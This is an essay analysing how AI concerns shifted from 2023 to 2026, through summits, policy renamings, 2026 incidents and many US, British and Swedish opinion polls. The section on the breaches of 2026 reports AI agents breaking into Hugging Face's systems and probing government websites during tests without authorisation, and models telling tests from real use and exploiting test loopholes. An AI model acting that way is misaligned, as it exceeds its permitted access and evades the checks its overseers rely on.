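Governments seemed to become more practical as AI advanced. The first international summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit. In Seoul in May 2024, the hosts added innovation and inclusiveness to safety on the agenda. Paris held the AI Action Summit in February 2025, where investment got much of the attention, and New Delhi held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

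Days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would focus on dangers such as AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The United States made a similar change that June, renaming its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

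The renamed British institute set aside bias, a practical concern, and helped run the secretariat for Bengio and colleagues' report, which has a chapter on loss of control. So the new name did not mean that officials had swapped speculative concerns for practical ones. Governments had commissioned that report after Bletchley. As AI came closer, the report moved in the opposite direction to the summits' names and gave less space to several harms AI was already causing. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. For 2026, after consultation, the team narrowed the report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's abilities, partly because a new United Nations panel would cover the broader subjects.

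Changes of government explain the timing of the American and British decisions better than how near AI seemed. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the British institute, and a Labour government that hoped AI would bring economic growth renamed it seven months after taking office. In the United States, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. Expert forecasts had been getting shorter under both presidents, so nearness cannot explain why Trump cancelled an order that Biden had signed.

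The hosts also had different interests. In a foreword to the 2026 report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw linked AI safety to inclusion and called for fair access to data and computing power. A summit in New Delhi could therefore sound more practical than one at Bletchley even if nobody who attended Bletchley had changed their mind.

Commercial rivalry pushed in the same direction. Weeks before the Paris summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that competed with the best American ones. At the summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. Saeri and colleagues' experts put competition between developers among the five most severe risks, because a company that slows down bears the losses itself while everyone shares the benefit. Rivalry depends on nearness in one respect, since nobody races to build a technology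 they don't expect until the next century. But a race can make governments talk less about both kinds of danger.

### The breaches of 2026

For most of the two years before the summer of 2026, people who predicted that AI would end in catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument, while attention went mostly to AI's economic promise and risks, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. This is a journalist's impression rather than a count, but it fits the common claim that concerns become more practical as a technology seems nearer.

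Then, in July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This happened during a test, without the knowledge of the OpenAI researchers running it. Hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had coordinated to reach the open internet. Other AI companies soon disclosed similar incidents.

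In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* quotes him as saying that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The head of one of Anthropic's safety research teams then publicly put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Ten years earlier, Christiano had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which used an imaginary cleaning robot as its example. The paper's lead author, Dario Amodei, who now ran Anthropic, also called that month for AI development to slow down.

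The companies also took some action. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported a broader pause, after OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already told staff he was open to slowing down. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. Trump promised the same day never to stifle AI.

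Speculative concern therefore grew just as the technology seemed nearest. OpenAI had released a new model, Astra, in September, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that it might mark the start of the AGI era. The release and the breaches came within weeks of each other, so nobody can say how much of the alarm came from the feeling that AGI had arrived and how much came from the shock of the breaches. Downs would have expected a dramatic event to cause alarm whether or not the technology was close.

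The administration that cancelled Biden's order in 2025 also sponsored the accord in 2026, so a change of government can't explain this turn, at least in the United States. Rivalry also continued. NDTV describes competition between the United States and China as the main obstacle to slowing down, and a voluntary accord lets each company decide how much it can do for safety without falling behind.

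The breach is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Slow adoption gives people time to correct mistakes, but it doesn't protect them from a system that does harm while its makers are still testing it. A defender of the view could reply that the remedy, better security around the tests, was an ordinary one.

### Has loss of control become a practical concern?

Some fears about AI have become practical for the companies that sell it, because acting on them delays products. AI agents have entered systems that nobody had authorised them to enter, and companies have stopped training models because of what their agents did. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics quoted by Insider.gr, wrote that safety was becoming a more immediate limit on the development of the leading models.

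Rules and tests had been accumulating before the breaches. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. Most such measures were voluntary, though a few governments had begun to turn them into law. Christiano, Amodei and their co-authors had warned in 2016 that a capable system might notice a trip wire and avoid it, and Bengio and colleagues described the same problem. By early 2026, models were more often telling tests apart from real use and exploiting loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

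In terms of the cleaning robot example, this is conversion, because the feared behaviour now appears in incident reports and safety plans. But the incidents were far smaller than the outcome Turing and Good had in mind. People discovered them and could still switch the systems off. A permanent loss of control would require AI that could stop people from doing either, and experts disagree about whether any system is close to that. They also disagree about how much to blame the AI for the breaches and how much to blame the people who instructed it and designed its surroundings.

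AI researchers still disagreed when the website Cybernews questioned 103 of them online between 1 and 9 October. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought AGI already existed and nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which probably describes the same survey, reports that more than half favoured either slowing or stopping it. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet most of them saw the greatest dangers in how people would use AI, much as AI Impacts' respondents had in 2023. The sample was small, and Cybernews is a news site rather than a research institute.

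In November, the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the chance between 60% and 80%, others thought it was low, and a third group said nobody knew enough to give a figure.

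In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes how discussion has changed among people who work on the subject. He remembers that at a 2017 meeting at Asilomar, academics left speculation to a separate group of futurists, one of whom greeted him by asking when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. In October 2026 he attended an event run by FAR.AI, a safety organisation, where the main topic was arguably recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion. His working group had to list the specific conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with it.

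The task was practical, and the group filled a spreadsheet. But one member refused to take part because he could not imagine a reasonable list, and the others' suggestions had little in common. Some wanted better protection against cyberattacks, while others wanted a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI with what is good for humanity. One condition, which Conitzer doesn't think was a joke, was that the resulting AI should not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes.

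Conitzer believes the members were picturing different futures. Some imagined a stronger version of today's AI, which would hack computers and prove theorems more easily. Others imagined AI that ran its own factories and robots but still reasoned in ways people could follow. A third possibility was AI whose thinking people could not understand at all, so that asking for their approval would be like asking a dog which country its owner should move to. Engineers can start work on the first case now, but Conitzer thinks people do not yet know how to think coherently about what they would be preparing for in the third.

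## What the public worried about, 2021 to 2026

Most people never write about AI or do research on it, so polls are the main evidence of what worries them. There are many polls about AI, but Our World in Data points out that most cover only a single date. Only polls that repeat the same questions over time can show whether worries changed as AI came to seem nearer.

### The same question since 2021

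Pew Research Center has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The figures below, from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026), show the share who said "more concerned". Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
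|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

Almost all of the rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was new. Pew also changed its wording after 2021, which may have affected the trend. AI became far more capable over the next three years, but overall concern stayed between 50% and 52%. Pew Research Center (2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, found that concern had kept climbing among people under 30, to 55%, while the rise among older people came mainly in the first two years.

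A person who fears extinction would probably choose "more concerned" on Pew's question even though it mentions daily life, so the answers don't measure practical concerns alone. Pew's question about jobs is easier to interpret because it names a practical concern. The share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

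People worry less about their own jobs than about jobs overall. YouGov (2025) found that 35% of American workers were concerned about losing their job or some of their hours to AI in July 2023, 34% in August 2024 and 35% in June 2025. The share was 36% in the spring of 2026, according to YouGov (2026), while 64% of all adults in the same poll thought AI would reduce the total number of jobs. Gallup, however, found growing worry that technology would make people's own jobs obsolete, so the evidence on personal worry is mixed. In a study of 16 worries about AI, Travis M. found that 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, while 2.4% were more worried for themselves than for society.

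### Fear that AI will end the human race

YouGov has also asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table combines those who were very concerned and somewhat concerned.

| Date | Sample | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
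| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The first figure comes from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). YouGov asked a smaller sample the same question that November. MarketingProfs, a trade publication, reported the low point in 2024.

The smaller polls have a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the ten-point fall between April 2023 and December 2024 is too large to be chance. AI improved throughout the three years from April 2023 to April 2026, but the fear of extinction fell and then returned to almost its starting level. To explain this, nearness would have to reduce fear in the first half and increase it in the second. Downs's attention cycle fits the first half better, because the series began three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, when AI was in the news, and alarm then faded.

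YouGov draws its samples from people who sign up to answer polls, the kind of sample Roser left out of his comparison. This sampling method matters more for the level of concern than for changes within one company's series. The question's position also changed. It was the last of three in April 2023, but in April 2026 it came after questions about deepfakes, weapons and a dozen other dangers, which may have made people gloomier.

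If practical concerns were replacing the fear of extinction, they should have grown while it shrank. Workers' fear for their own jobs hardly moved during the fall. During the recovery, several practical concerns rose alongside the fear of extinction:

| Worry | March 2025 | June 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ending the human race (very or somewhat concerned) | 37% | 43% | 45% |
| Misleading deepfakes (very concerned) | 58% | 63% | 63% |
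| Dependence on technology (very concerned) | 45% | 50% | 49% |
| Less human creativity and drive (very concerned) | 44% | 49% | 50% |
| Less face-to-face contact (very concerned) | 41% | 46% | 47% |

People added new worries about AI to the ones they already had. Concern about different dangers moved in similar ways, which also suggests that many people have a general feeling about AI, good or bad, that affects their answers about each one.

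### Why liberals moved and conservatives did not

In September 2026, 61% of American liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity, up from 42% in 2023, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Among conservatives, the figure went from 45% to 44%.

Pew's results split similarly. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats, fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, and did not change significantly among moderates in either party. The national figure has held steady since 2023 even though liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans moved in opposite directions. On the left, practical concerns grew along with speculative ones, as the share of Democrats expecting job losses rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026. The share of Republicans expecting them barely changed,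 from 70% to 68%.

Nearness alone cannot easily explain the difference between liberals and conservatives, because both groups saw the same products arrive and could read the same warnings. It would explain the difference if only liberals had come to expect powerful AI much sooner, but neither Pew's question nor YouGov's measures when people expect it.

Politics is a more likely explanation. Republicans were more worried than Democrats while Joe Biden was president, but by 2026, when Donald Trump was president and promoting AI, Democrats were more worried. People may fear a powerful technology more when they distrust whoever oversees it. In October 2026, 92% of Democrats disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Some Republicans may also take their view from Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax". But Republican concern fell four points between 2023 and 2024, before he returned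 to office, so the change of president can't be the whole explanation.

Nearness could still matter in combination with distrust, because an imminent technology may look like a danger to people who distrust the government and an opportunity to those who trust it. Some of the rise among liberals may also be a reaction to the summer's breaches, which came before YouGov's latest figures.

The gap between the parties depends on the question, too. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* (2026) reports that 52% of 1,004 registered voters polled in late February and early March were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. Very conservative voters were the most worried group, at 63%. Yet a YouGov poll from February and March found Democrats more concerned than Republicans, by 46% to 37%, that "a technology" would end the human race. The polls were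 too close together for timing to explain the difference. Being controlled may frighten conservatives more than the dangers in the other questions do.

Two polls from September disagree about whether concern about AI follows party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults taken the same week, reports that views did not closely follow party or age. Liberals have clearly become more worried about extinction, but other people fear advanced AI too.

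### How 73% and 33% can both be right

On 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI threatening human survival. Two weeks later, ABC News, *The Washington Post* and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Both surveys recruited people at random. The difference between their results doesn't necessarily mean that public opinion changed.

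The two questions measured different things. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Respondents to the ABC poll rated how great the risk of extinction was. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone may be very concerned, but may not call that a high risk.

The headline figures also count different answers. Quinnipiac's 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned, while the ABC figure counts only people who chose "high risk". In a group of 100 people, 33 might think the risk is high and be concerned, 40 might think it is lower but still be concerned, and 27 might not be concerned. Quinnipiac's question would then produce 73% and ABC's 33%, without anyone answering inconsistently.

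A third poll helps show how the numbers fit together. The research firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The strongest answers in the three polls are close together:

| Poll | Strongest answers | With the next answer added |
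|---|---|---|
| Politico | 37% almost certain or significant risk | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | 38% very concerned | 73% |
| ABC | 33% high risk | – |

Differences in wording could explain much of the apparent 28-point rise from YouGov's 45% in April to Quinnipiac's 73% in September. More people will agree that something could threaten humanity than will worry that it is going to end it. When an earlier YouGov poll asked registered voters whether AI could someday threaten humanity's existence, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said yes, according to WIOD's *Poll* (August 2023).

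Answers to repeated questions changed much less in 2026. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53% did, despite the breaches and warnings in between. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society went from 36% in August to 39% in September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, so a three-point change could easily be chance.

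### Which worries come first

Fewer people worry about extinction than about practical dangers when a poll includes both. In the ABC poll, the share who saw a high risk was 73% for AI hacking secure computers, 65% for many jobs disappearing, 62% for people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, and 54% for greater economic inequality. Extinction had the lowest share of the five. In YouGov's April poll, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes, 45% about jobs and 18% about the end of the human race. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also thought immediate harms were more likely than extinction.

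When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% of people said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said AI agents harming humanity by themselves. The CBS poll also found more worry about misuse. Either worry could be practical or speculative. Someone might fear a dictator using AI that nobody can build yet, and AI agents had already broken into a company's systems without being told to.

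Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* covers Chapman University's annual ranking of American fears, based on answers from the spring of 2026. AI reached the top ten for the first time, with fear of it harming politics third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and fear of it hurting the economy seventh. AI replacing people at work was in the top 25 but well below both. Again, people seemed more worried about the country than about themselves.

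People can also expect a catastrophe and still care more about other issues when they vote. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. In the poll, 27% of respondents thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two.

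"Don't care" is too strong, because anyone who named the economy and health care had no choices left. Americans' attitudes to war and the atomic bomb in 1946 were similar.

### When people expect powerful AI

More Americans now expect AI to affect them soon than a few years ago. In Fox's polls, the share of voters who thought AI would change life in the United States "a lot" in the next few years rose from 43% in 2023 to 53% in 2026. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected.

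People can expect AI to change daily life without expecting it to get much better. In April, YouGov asked people to compare AI with professionals at 22 kinds of work, now and in ten years. Each person rated a random selection of these. The table gives the share who thought AI was, or would be, better than professionals.

| Work | Now | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
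| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing illness | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |

The public expected the next decade to make surprisingly little difference, except in a few areas such as medicine and driving. Some respondents may have repeated their earlier answers to save effort, but many probably do not picture AI improving quickly. In the same poll, 10% thought AI was already more intelligent than people, 44% thought it was likely to become so eventually, and 27% thought this was unlikely.

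*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a Swedish survey that asked more directly about dates. Of 4,046 randomly sampled adults, 1,026 responded between June and October 2024. They first said whether AI would ever lead to each of six developments. Those who said yes then chose how soon they expected it, from less than a year to more than 20 years.

| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
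|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57% | 25% | 17% |
| Large rise in unemployment | 28% | 13% | 59% |
| Serious harm to democracy | 28% | 11% | 61% |
| Much higher living standards | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| AI that does every job as well as people | 13% | 15% | 72% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 10% | 25% | 66% |

Most Swedes thought AGI and superintelligence would never happen, rather than happen in the distant future. Among those who did expect AI to match people at every job, the typical estimate was 11 to 15 years, and only about a fifth chose more than 20. An average date alone would leave out the 72% who said never.

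More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than AI that could do every job (28%). This is strange because, in Good's argument, a machine that matches people at intellectual work comes before superintelligence. Many respondents may have been picturing a dangerous computer that can't do physical jobs such as cutting hair. The researchers point out that mentioning jobs may also have made people more sceptical, as it did in AI Impacts' survey.

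### Do people who expect AI sooner fear different things?

In the Swedish results, people who expected mass unemployment sooner also tended to expect superintelligence sooner. The correlation was 0.51, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both answers put people in exactly the same order. This gives little sign that people become more practical when AI seems nearer. If they did, those who expected AI soon should worry about jobs and not superintelligence.

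People who expected one of these outcomes also tended to expect the others. Fors Connolly and colleagues used a statistical method to sort people by their pattern of answers. In the most worried group, which made up 42% of the sample, about 70% expected mass unemployment and 65% expected uncontrollable superintelligence. In the optimistic group, 47% of the sample, the figures were 21% and 11%. No group emerged that feared unemployment but dismissed superintelligence, although the method could have produced one. CBS likewise found that Americans who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about its other effects.

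The Swedish survey measured what people expected, not how much they worried. It took place only once, so it can't show what happens when someone comes to expect the technology sooner. But it suggests that the public is not divided between people with practical worries and people with speculative ones.

AI is also nearer to people who use it every day. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 American adults in June and July and grouped them by how often they had used AI in the past month. Of those who never used it, 54% expected it to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users. But the groups agreed on two practical subjects, with 58% of non-users and 57% of heavy users expecting harm to jobs, and 68% of non-users and 69% of heavy users expecting harm to privacy.

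People who use AI heavily therefore tend to have a better opinion of it in general, but they don't tend to worry less about jobs or privacy. Heavy use may not cause the better opinion, since people who dislike AI have a reason to avoid it. In YouGov's December 2024 poll, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more likely than respondents overall to be concerned that it would end the human race (49% compared with 36%).

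### Britain

There is less British polling, but YouGov had spent six years tracking what Britons see as the top threats to human survival. Its *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reported a sudden ten-point rise in the number naming AI. The fear of extinction grew in the year that chatbots became familiar, the opposite of what the usual claim predicts. But AI executives also signed the extinction statement in 2023, so the warnings may have had more effect than the chatbots.

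By May 2026, practical concerns were also widespread. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects and six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it created. Half expected the impact to be worse than that of a normal recession, and one in five expected civil unrest. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported a further rise in worry that autumn, after another series of warnings.

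### Data centres

In 2026, American opinion changed most sharply on data centres. AI companies need these large halls of computers, which use a lot of electricity and often water. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people whether they supported new ones in their area, first in February and March and again in June and July. Opposition rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition from 31% to 44%.

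Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people both times, so new respondents cannot explain the change. Among these people, opposition rose by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 9 to 16). But the share of the full sample expecting AI itself to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance.

Opposition to data centres rose in both parties, unlike the pattern for extinction, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. In the ABC poll in October, 66% of Americans opposed new data centres in the country and 72% opposed one in their own community, as did 78% of people in rural areas. The ABC figures aren't evidence of a further rise since the summer, because Annenberg let people answer "neither", and a quarter did.

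Objections to data centres are mostly practical. Neighbours complain about noise. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity as Industry* describes an Associated Press poll in which about 60% of people supported limits on new data centres, and respondents worried about local water supplies and electricity prices. The share of Democrats who were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from about half in 2025 to about two thirds.

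Opposition to data centres is the best example in the polls of a practical concern growing as something gets closer, in distance as well as time. It did not replace the fear of extinction, which had grown among liberals by September. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that the two are separate kinds of opposition to AI, and Annenberg's results support this. Heavy users of AI had a much better opinion of it than people who never used it, but 60% of them opposed local data centres, compared with 64% of non-users. Someone who objects to the noise or the electricity bill may have no opinion about superintelligence, just as people could worry about nanoparticles in sunscreen without believing in Drexler's assemblers.
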